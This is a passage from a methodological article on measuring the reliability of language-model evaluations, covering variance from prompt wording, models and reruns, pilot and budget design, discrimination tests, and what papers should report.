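The usual check is to rerun one combination of wording and model and see whether the marks agree. Across the 12 combinations, agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.91 to 0.94. The table predicts this. When wording and model stay fixed, their interactions with the requests repeat in every run, so they look like signal:

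(1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072) / (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 1.367 / 1.475 = 0.93

The generalizability coefficient instead treats them as error, because another acceptable wording or model would have ranked the requests differently:

1.089 / 1.475 = 0.74

The denominator is the same in both, and the marks are equally noisy. The fall from 0.93 to 0.74 comes entirely from counting 0.278 of variance as error instead of signal.

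A decision study, or D-study, then predicts how reliable other designs would be. Averaging over several wordings (n_w), models (n_m) and runs (n_r) divides each error term by the number of conditions it averages over:

error = 0.052/n_w + 0.154/n_m + 0.072/(n_w n_m) + 0.108/(n_w n_m n_r)

The coefficient is 1.089 / (1.089 + error).

| Wordings | Models | Runs | Calls per request | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
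| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

Removing run noise entirely would raise the coefficient only to 1.089 / 1.367 = 0.80. Using two wordings with two models, which takes four calls, shrinks every error term. The error then totals 0.026 + 0.077 + 0.018 + 0.027 = 0.148, and the coefficient is 1.089 / 1.237 = 0.88.

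These figures assume the researcher wants marks that other models would also give. If the claim concerns only one model, the request × model variance counts as signal rather than error. One run of one wording then has a coefficient of 1.243 / 1.475 = 0.84. Two wordings, run once each, would reach 0.91, about the same as unlimited reruns of one wording.

The coefficient also applies only to ranking requests. When scores are compared with a pass mark, the general severity of a wording or model matters too, and adding those three variances (0.053, 0.077 and 0.009) to the error lowers the single-run figure from 0.74 to 0.67.

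### What averaging cannot remove

Kishore built a fault into the simulation to show a limit of the method. All three models gave extra marks for length, 0.23 points more than human raters did for each standard deviation of length. Since this bias was present in every wording and model, the method counted it as real differences between requests, which raised the coefficient. The averaged marks still correlated at 0.88 with the human raters' average. The fault became visible only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human marks with the length of each request.

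Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found signs in real data that models share a fault. They had 16 models rate the teaching in transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, using several prompts. The models' ratings agreed more with each other than with those of trained observers. Hardy and Kim then used generalizability theory to analyze the squared gap between each rating and the students' measured learning gains. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variance in this gap. Combining several models worsened the match with learning gains.

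The remaining 85% is not all shared bias, because every model's rating of a lesson is compared with the same estimate of learning, and an error in that estimate affects all of their gaps. But even on a cautious reading, averaging over more models and prompts would leave most of the mismatch.

### Total evaluation error

Researchers often want the uncertainty of one average, such as the share of safe replies, and not a ranking of items. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses variance components for this in a framework called total evaluation error. For one model at a fixed temperature, the main terms are

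Var(average) = σ²_item/N + σ²_wording/W + σ²_item×wording/(NW) + σ²_run/(NWR)

Here *N* is the number of items, *W* the number of wordings and *R* the number of runs of each. The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √N. It accounts for the terms with *N* in the denominator but omits σ²_wording/W, which adding items does not reduce.

Suppose a model scores about 50%, and changing the wording of the instructions moves the score with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With 100 items, the usual standard error is 5 points, and including the variation from wording raises it to √(5² + 2²) = 5.4. A nominal 95% interval based on the usual standard error therefore contains the average over wordings 93% of the time. With 10,000 items, the usual standard error is 0.5 points and the full one is 2.1, so the nominal 95% interval contains that average only about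 37% of the time.

The same thing happened in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies. Messing had three models judge 4,676 of these pairs under five wordings of the instructions, and used the average over all 15 combinations as the target. Intervals from a single judge and wording contained the target about 95% of the time with 100 pairs, but only 79% with 2,000. Intervals that included terms for judge and wording contained it at least 95% of the time.

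Across Messing's applications, the usual standard errors were 40–60% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

The largest source of variation depends on the task. For AILuminate, a safety benchmark, Messing took 141 replies from four models and had three judge models rate them as safe or unsafe. Each judge used five versions of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats. The choice of judges contributed 43.8% of the variance of the average safety rating, and disagreement between judges over particular replies contributed another 16.7%. Differences between replies in the same hazard category contributed 20.8%. Repeats contributed less than 0.5%, because the design averaged that noise over tens of thousands of calls.

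### Why estimates of the effect of wording disagree

In the same AILuminate analysis, wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, while in Brittlebench, changes to the prompt accounted for around half of the variance for many models. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas a model listed.

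| Source | Share | What it is a share of | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messing, AILuminate | Under 0.5% | Variance of an average over 5 wordings and 3 judges | Wording of the judges' instructions |
| Romanou and colleagues, most open models | About 50% | Variance of single right-or-wrong results | Typos, padding, added context and paraphrases of the questions |
| Haase and colleagues, originality | 36% | Variance of single replies across 12 models | Five prompting strategies and four minor edits |
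| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | 4% | The same | The same |

Much of the disagreement disappears once the shares refer to the same thing. The AILuminate figure leaves out the interaction between wording and judge, which was 12.4%. That interaction is also an effect of wording, because it arises when new instructions make one judge stricter and another more lenient. The figure also describes an average, and averaging had already removed most of the effect. Messing's formula divides the interaction by the number of wordings times the number of judges, which is 15. With one wording and one judge, the interaction term would be 15 times as large, while the two other terms that involve judges would triple.

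| Source of variance | Five wordings, three judges | One wording, one judge | Share with one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording × judge | 12.4 | 186.0 | 48% |
| Judge | 43.8 | 131.4 | 34% |
| Reply × judge | 16.7 | 50.1 | 13% |
| Reply | 20.8 | 20.8 | 5% |

This calculation ignores the smaller terms, but it reproduces Messing's projection that three wordings and three judges would cut the standard error of the single-judge design by 49%. In a safety test with one judge and one set of instructions, that judge's response to the wording would therefore be the largest source of error, at nearly half of the variance.

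Each source's share of the variance also depends on which other sources are in the total. Differences between models made up 41% of the variance in originality. A study of only one model has no such differences, and the model's particular response to each prompt (another 12%) becomes part of the prompt effect. On average, the prompt's share would then be (36.4 + 12.1) / (36.4 + 12.1 + 10.6) = 82%. The models were also asked to find uses for only one object, so the total includes no variance between items.

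The prompt's share of the variance can rise even when the effect of wording stays the same. If prompt changes contribute a variance of 0.05 and differences between questions contribute 0.15, the prompt's share is 25%. If models improve until the differences between questions contribute only 0.05, the prompt's share becomes 50%. Romanou and colleagues found that prompt changes accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. They give a similar explanation, suggesting that many models have reached similar competence on these tests.

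The changes also differed in severity. In Brittlebench's multiple-choice tests, the worst typo or spacing change lowered a model's accuracy by 6 to 9 points on average, and the worst padding lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 22. The worst paraphrase lowered accuracy by about a point or less for most models, but by almost 6 for GPT-5. Haase and colleagues' ten prompts included strategies such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet, which changes the request rather than rewording it. Their minor edits, including a paraphrase and added spelling errors, scored about the same as the original prompt, so most of the 36% comes from the strategies.

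Finally, a prompt can affect one outcome but not another. None of Haase and colleagues' prompts asked for a specific number of ideas, so it is unsurprising that the prompts had little effect on the number produced.

To estimate how much wording matters, a researcher therefore has to run a pilot with the same task and outcome as the planned study, and with the kind of rewording that the study's claim covers. Estimates from other studies cannot replace this pilot.

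### Running a small crossed pilot

A pilot for a multiple-choice probe of one model could use 60 questions drawn at random from the full set, six wordings of the instructions and two orders of the options. Running every combination once takes 60 × 6 × 2 = 720 calls. Repeating 180 randomly chosen combinations, with the repeats scattered among the other calls, measures the run noise and brings the total to 900.

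The wordings need the most care. Kishore recommends fixing the content of the instructions first, then varying only features that should not matter, and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent. Paraphrases that change the task inflate the estimate of wording variance, while near-copies make it too low. Messing had a language model write the variants and treats the resulting estimate as a lower bound, since people's wordings would probably differ more.

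Six wordings are better than three because a variance estimated from only a few values is very imprecise. If wording effects are normally distributed and there is no other noise, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from three wordings runs from 0.27 to 39 times the estimate. With six wordings, it runs from 0.39 to 6 times the estimate, and with ten, from 0.47 to 3.3 times. In Kishore's simulation, the estimate of 0.077 for differences in severity between three models had an interval of 0.020 to 4.136.

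Researchers can roughly estimate the variance from each source using disagreement rates. If 6% of the repeated combinations change between right and wrong, the run variance is half that, or 0.03. If answers to the same question in the same order disagree 14.2% of the time when the wording differs, wording adds a variance of (0.142 − 0.06) / 2 = 0.041. The same calculation for the two orders gives the variance due to order.

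The next step is to divide the 0.041 into a shared effect, which moves the scores on all questions together, and an effect that differs from question to question. Adding more questions cannot average out the shared effect. A linear mixed model, which both Kishore and Messing use, estimates all the components together. It can also handle missing marks. When Kishore deleted 3% of the marks at random, no component changed by more than 0.001. If nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, the researcher should check the results with a model designed for yes/no outcomes.

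If every question has its own paraphrases, no paraphrase effect is shared across questions. The third paraphrase of a question about France is unrelated to the third paraphrase of one about algebra, so their effects average out as the number of questions grows. The usual standard error does not include the variation that shared instructions, answer formats and system prompts can cause.

Evaluations should record the result of every call, not just the total score of each run. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five runs each, estimating the run noise from the spread of the five totals gave an estimate with about 500 times the variance of one based on the spread within each question.

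Pilots identify the largest source of variation more reliably than they estimate its size. Messing used 30 items and three wordings from a larger study of political ideology to predict the variance of the full design. The prediction was within 5.8% for one scoring method and 25.5% too low for the other, but it ranked the sources correctly for both. With three wordings, nominal 95% intervals may contain the true value only 80–90% of the time. A parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model many times, corrects this.

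### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the pilot gives these variances for a probe on which the model gets about 67% right: 0.12 between questions, 0.001 for the shared effect of wording, 0.04 for question × wording, 0.03 for question × order and 0.03 for runs. The shared wording effect looks negligible next to the others, at less than 0.5% of the total. Assume also that the correct answer appears equally often in every slot, so that order has no shared effect. With *O* as the number of orders, the variance of the average score is

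0.12/N + 0.001/W + 0.04/(N × calls with different wordings) + 0.03/(N × orders per question) + 0.03/(all calls)

where *W* is the total number of wordings in the study. The table compares five ways to spend 4,800 calls.

| Questions | Calls per question | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | Four runs of one wording in one order | 3.4 points |
| 4,800 | One run of one wording in one order | 3.2 points |
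| 1,200 | Four wordings, all in one order | 2.0 points |
| 1,200 | Four wordings, each in a different order | 1.9 points |
| 1,200 | Four wordings from a pool of 16, each in a different order | 1.4 points |

In the first design, the shared wording effect accounts for 0.001 of the total variance of 0.00116, and adding repeats or questions does not reduce that contribution. A researcher who calculated the uncertainty only from the spread between the four runs would report a standard error of 0.25 points, but the full standard error is 3.4 points.

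The last design does best because not every question needs every wording. Each question can get four wordings from the pool, as long as every wording appears equally often. A larger pool takes more time to write and check, but it doesn't require more calls.

Repeats are the least useful way to use extra calls when the aim is a precise average over questions and wordings. A call with a new question or wording reduces run noise as much as a repeat would, and it also reduces the error from having sampled only some questions or wordings. Messing tested this on MMLU with a pool of 200 questions. Running each question three times under one wording wasted two-thirds of the calls. Adding new questions first, then new wordings once the pool ran out, eventually halved the error with the same number of calls.

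Returns also diminish quickly. For AILuminate, using three wordings and three judges required nine times as many judge scores as using one of each and cut the standard error by 49%. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats required 120 times as many scores as the original setup and cut the standard error by only another 5%.

Repeats are more useful for comparing two models on a fixed set of questions. Both models should answer the same questions under the same wordings, because difficulties they share then cancel out of the difference. In Wang's example, which uses the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if their results are treated as unrelated. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and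 4. With only 164 problems and one prompt, repeats are the main remaining way to reduce the noise. But the lower threshold applies only to that prompt, and rewording it could change the gap between the models.

A study of individual answers needs to divide the runs differently. The design with 16 wordings estimates the average precisely, but it tests each question under only four wordings and never repeats a combination. To estimate how often a particular answer flips, a researcher would use fewer questions, put each through every wording and order, and run at least some of the combinations twice.

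## Which checks a claim needs

A probe's scores can stay stable across reruns and rewording even when the probe measures nothing. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (Kong and Cao, 2026) reports such a case from tests of CORA, a procedure for auditing websites. In CORA, a model that reads images and text scores how much repetition a web page contains.

Kong and Cao rendered seven versions of one shop page. One was a baseline, and the other six repeated decoration, information or interactive steps either a little or a lot. They gave each version to Qwen2.5-VL-3B as a screenshot, as a written record of the page, and as both together, with three seeds for each form. They also ran the combined form twice per version at temperature 0, for a total of 77 calls.

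The prompt contained an example reply with four scores of 0 and five of 100. All 77 replies copied this pattern, although five stopped before the end. All seven pairs of temperature-0 runs matched byte for byte. The scores also agreed across the seeds and the three ways of presenting the page, so comparing formulations would not have revealed the problem. Pages with little repetition got the same scores as pages with a lot, even though the prompt included labels that revealed the difference.

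The example probably caused the copying, but Kong and Cao could not confirm this. When they removed the example or replaced its numbers with words, none of the seven replies contained usable scores.

### The CORA release rule

CORA publishes a model's scores only if they pass every test on a list. Kong and Cao applied these tests to two models on 42 new synthetic pages. The new prompt hid the labels, asked for "low", "medium" or "high", and had no numbers in its example.

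| Requirement | Threshold | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in the required format | At least 95% | 62.7% | 0% |
| Valid replies that cite 2–4 pieces of evidence | All | 41% | – |
| Neighbouring levels of repetition in the right order | All | 10.2% | 0% |
| Cited evidence that matches the page | At least 90% | 0% | – |
| Correct target for the user's task | At least 90% | 20.6% | 0% |
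| Pairs of reruns that are valid and identical | At least 95% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Valid replies with the most common set of scores | Under 20% | 20.3% | – |

The ordering test checks whether scores rise when the researchers add repetition. The evidence tests require the model to point to elements that exist on the page. The last test detects a model that gives every page the same scores. The rule also excludes scores for any quality the researchers did not vary on purpose.

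Both models gave byte-identical replies in all 42 pairs of reruns, but many of those replies were invalid, so the rule counts only pairs of valid replies.

Qwen's 10.2% on ordering is below the roughly 13% that random answers would score. A model that picks one of three levels at random for each page would put a third of the pairs in the right order, but if 62.7% of replies are valid, both replies in a pair are valid only about 39% of the time. With the old prompt, Qwen got none of the 108 comparisons right on the same pages. It may have improved on that only because it stopped giving constant answers, without responding to the pages any better.

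To test the rule, Kong and Cao wrote 16 sets of artificial replies with deliberate faults. A simpler rule that checked only the format and the reruns released 10 sets, while the full rule released none. They later found that the full rule, which did not then require 2–4 pieces of evidence, released all eight sets in which some replies cited too much or too little. Adding that requirement fixed the problem, but a list of checks like this catches only the faults its designers anticipated.

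The evidence for CORA is narrow. Both models are small, the 42 pages share one layout, and nobody compared the scores with human ratings. Neither model passed, so the results show that the rule can reject bad scores, but not that the scores it releases would be accurate.

### Tests of discrimination

A useful score stays about the same when an irrelevant feature changes, and it changes when a relevant one does. A test of discrimination checks that the score responds to relevant changes. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* gives the example of a model that assigns probabilities of 0.80 to "urgent", 0.15 to "routine" and 0.05 to "unsure". After a paraphrase, the probabilities might be 0.79, 0.16 and 0.05. After a negation that reverses the meaning, they should be closer to 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05. A model that gave the original probabilities in all three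 cases would be perfectly stable, but it wouldn't help anyone decide who needs urgent care.

In that work's experiments, the estimates barely moved under paraphrase and moved in the right direction when the evidence changed. They also moved when the same evidence was reordered, which they should not have. Variation between repeats made up less than 2% of the squared error for both models tested. The remaining error was the same on every repeat, so more reruns would not have reduced it.

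For questions with two possible answers, researchers can test whether a model tells the cases apart by using pairs whose correct answers differ, such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?". A model that always answers "Yes" gets half of the individual questions right but never gets both questions in a pair right. Random guessing gets both right in a quarter of the pairs.

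Stability requirements can also be too strict. In *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026), a model assessed 72 synthetic job-interview answers, each written in three styles (216 texts in all). One rule withheld a recommendation unless all three versions led to the same one. It withheld 11 recommendations that the system would otherwise have made, and 10 of those agreed with the reference judgments. The rule therefore seems to have removed ten sound recommendations and only one error, although the references came partly from AI and may be wrong. When one version leads to a different recommendation, reporting the disagreement may be more useful than discarding the result.

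### Matching the checks to the claim

Few claims need every check. The table lists what each kind of claim requires and what remains open after it passes.

| Claim | Checks it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "This file reproduces our number" | A rerun under the same decoding contract | Whether another wording would change the number |
| "This product prompt has not regressed" | The same prompt and requests before and after the change, with repeats | How other prompts would perform |
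| "Model A beats model B" | Several wordings and a paired comparison on the same questions | Whether the lead extends to other tasks |
| "The model knows, prefers or believes X" | Repeats, rewording, reordering and a test of discrimination | Whether X holds in settings outside the test |
| "These two groups of texts differ", where a model labels the texts | Human labels for a random sample, plus several models and wordings | Whether the human labels are right |

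A repeatability claim can mean two things. In the narrower sense, researchers can recompute the reported number from saved replies. This checks only the analysis, but if they save every reply, they can do it even after the provider withdraws the model. In the broader sense, they can call the model again and get the same result, which also checks whether the same decoding settings produce the same replies.

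The claim about a product prompt is hard to support because it asserts that nothing got worse. Suppose a company runs 200 customer requests before and after a model update. Ten results go from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, a net loss of 3 percentage points. If the update had no effect, each changed result would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 10–4 would occur 18% of the time (the exact McNemar test). The loss is not statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.6 points to a gain of 0.6. The company should decide beforehand how large a loss it can accept, then check that the interval excludes anything worse. Running each version several times would show how many of the 14 results change even without the update.

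The McNemar test has little power to detect a shift when few answers change. Sun and colleagues used it to test the effect of reversing the instruction to "No or Yes" and found no significant shift in any condition. But no condition had more than two changed answers, and two changes in the same direction give a p-value of 0.5. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six changes in the same direction.

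A comparison of two models depends on the prompt wording as well as the questions. Suppose model A leads model B by 6, 5 and 2 points under three wordings and trails by 1 point under a fourth. The average lead is 3 points, but its 95% interval across wordings like these runs from −2 to 8. A study that used only the first wording would have reported a clear 6-point lead.

Claims about what a model knows, prefers or believes need the most checks, and even those checks may cover only a small part of the claim. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 game tokens and a sure amount, which ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. The researchers presented each choice 50 times at temperature 1.0. The design also tests whether a model discriminates between sure amounts, because its switching point can be found only if it refuses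 small ones and accepts large ones.

That point hardly moved for three of the four frontier models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, its standard deviation across repeats was at most 0.034 tokens. Changing the order of the options, the layout or the reply format moved it by less than 0.2. The researchers also tried 37 rewordings and 31 added sentences that should not matter. After they left out the most variable fifth of each set, the point moved by less than 0.01. Claude Opus 5's switching point moved by 0.4 to 1.5 tokens, depending on the change. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures measure spread, so a higher number means less stability.)

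GPT-5.6 Sol switched between the gamble and a sure amount where a risk-neutral agent would, at the gamble's average payoff of 10 tokens. It was also risk-neutral when the average payoff was $10, but at $10 million it would accept a sure amount about 8% below the average. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore conclude that the token results do not establish a general policy. They also suggest that newer models are stable because they calculate the average payoff, which is the same however the question is worded. If so, the stability may reflect arithmetic more than an attitude to risk.

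### The case for one fixed prompt

Using one fixed prompt for every model ensures that differences in scores do not come from differences in prompts, and it keeps new results comparable with old ones. It also takes less work. Testing six wordings requires six times as many calls unless the researcher tests fewer questions, and someone has to write the wordings and check that they are equivalent. If a product uses a single template, that template is part of what the company wants to test, and an average over wordings that no customer will trigger would not describe that product.

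The rankings of Hua and colleagues support this practice when models are far apart. One prompt can separate a strong model from a weak one, but closely matched models may change order under another prompt. With a judge model scoring the replies of small open models and stronger commercial ones, the average rank correlation between prompt templates was 0.81 to 0.96 across the six benchmarks, where 1 means an identical order. Among the four open models alone, the correlation stayed high on ARC-Challenge but was 0.74 on OpenbookQA and only 0.50 on GPQA-Diamond.

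The argument from comparability also weakens when developers choose their own prompts. MTEB, a widely used benchmark for embedding models, scores each model with one prompt per task, which the developer may supply. Embedding models turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six small models on 11 tasks with about 40 prompts each. When bge-large used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. With the best prompts for one model and the worst for its rivals, any of the six could come first. The second result is an upper limit for outside developers, who don't control their rivals' prompts, but a research team comparing models controls all the prompts.

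Picking the best prompt is unreliable too. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, compared 20 prompts on five random subsets of a benchmark, using greedy decoding. For Qwen2.5-7B on subsets of 200 MMLU questions, the rank correlation between subsets averaged 0.86, yet pairs of subsets agreed on the best prompt only 10% of the time. The seed in this study selected the questions, so fixing it would have produced the same winner every time. The top prompts often had similar scores, so choosing the wrong one may make little difference. The winning score is still likely to be too high because the winner was partly lucky, so a company should retest the chosen prompt on new questions.

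If customers type their own requests into a fixed template, a test of the product still has to vary those requests. If developers tuned the template on an old model, a lower score after switching to a new model shows that the product got worse, but not that the new model is worse, since another template might suit it better.

### The cost of a mismatch

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often researchers would reach wrong conclusions if they used models to label texts. One typical hypothesis is that British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The team tested 2,361 hypotheses with human labels and again with labels from 18 models, using five to seven prompts per task at temperature 0. They counted an error whenever a model's labels led to a different conclusion from the human labels about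 whether there was a significant difference or about its direction.

For the best models, the average error rate across prompts was about 31%. GPT-4o's labels produced a false difference in 26.3% of the tests where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 31.7% of the time and reversed it 4.3% of the time. Weighting the two cases equally gives an error rate of (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2 ≈ 31.2%. Random labels would have given about 53%.

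Rerunning the same model and prompt at temperature 0 would have reproduced most of these errors. On one task, even labels that scored 0.96 out of 1 on F1, a common measure of accuracy, led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. Labelling errors that are more common in one group of texts than in the other can create or hide a difference between the groups.

The 31% includes many borderline cases. A p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as an error, and the error rate approached 70% for hypotheses near the 0.05 threshold. The best models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

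Baumann and colleagues also report that for 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive. This is largely because there were at least 90 combinations for each task. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would occur 99% of the time. The 31% is a better guide to the risk for an honest researcher, since the 94.4% reflects how easily a dishonest one could find a desired result.

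Improving the prompt would not have helped much, since adding examples or detail accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that the researchers could explain. Human labels helped more. With 100 human labels alone, the false-positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. But small samples miss real differences, and even 1,000 human labels left an overall error rate of about 20%.

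Many benchmark papers also lack the checks their claims need. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most offered no statistical support for a claim that one model beats another. About half (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to.

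The review also found that 78.2% of the papers defined the ability or property they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Without an agreed definition, researchers can't settle which changes should affect a score. These percentages are approximate because reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately. The review covers papers only up to 2024.

### What a paper should report

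Bean and colleagues and Baumann and colleagues both provide checklists for researchers. Together with the checks described above, they suggest that a paper should report:

- the exact claim, a definition of the construct, and the changes that should and should not move the score, all fixed before the researchers see the answers
- the full decoding contract, the dates of the runs and every raw reply
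- every wording and answer order, with an account of who judged them equivalent and how often the judges disagreed
- every model and prompt the researchers tried, including those they dropped, and how they chose the final ones
- the number of repeats and the flip rate between them, next to the flip rates for wording and order and the number of versions behind each
- the results of a test of discrimination, and the share of replies that gave the most common answer
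- the number of refusals and unreadable replies, with the total number of calls as the denominator
- an uncertainty interval for each main result, with a list of the sources of variation it includes, and paired differences wherever two models answered the same questions
- a comparison of the parser or judge model with human labels, because averaging over prompts cannot remove a bias that all of them share, such as the simulated preference for long answers
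- the models, languages, tasks and settings that the claim covers

A paper that claims only to reproduce a number can stop after the second item.
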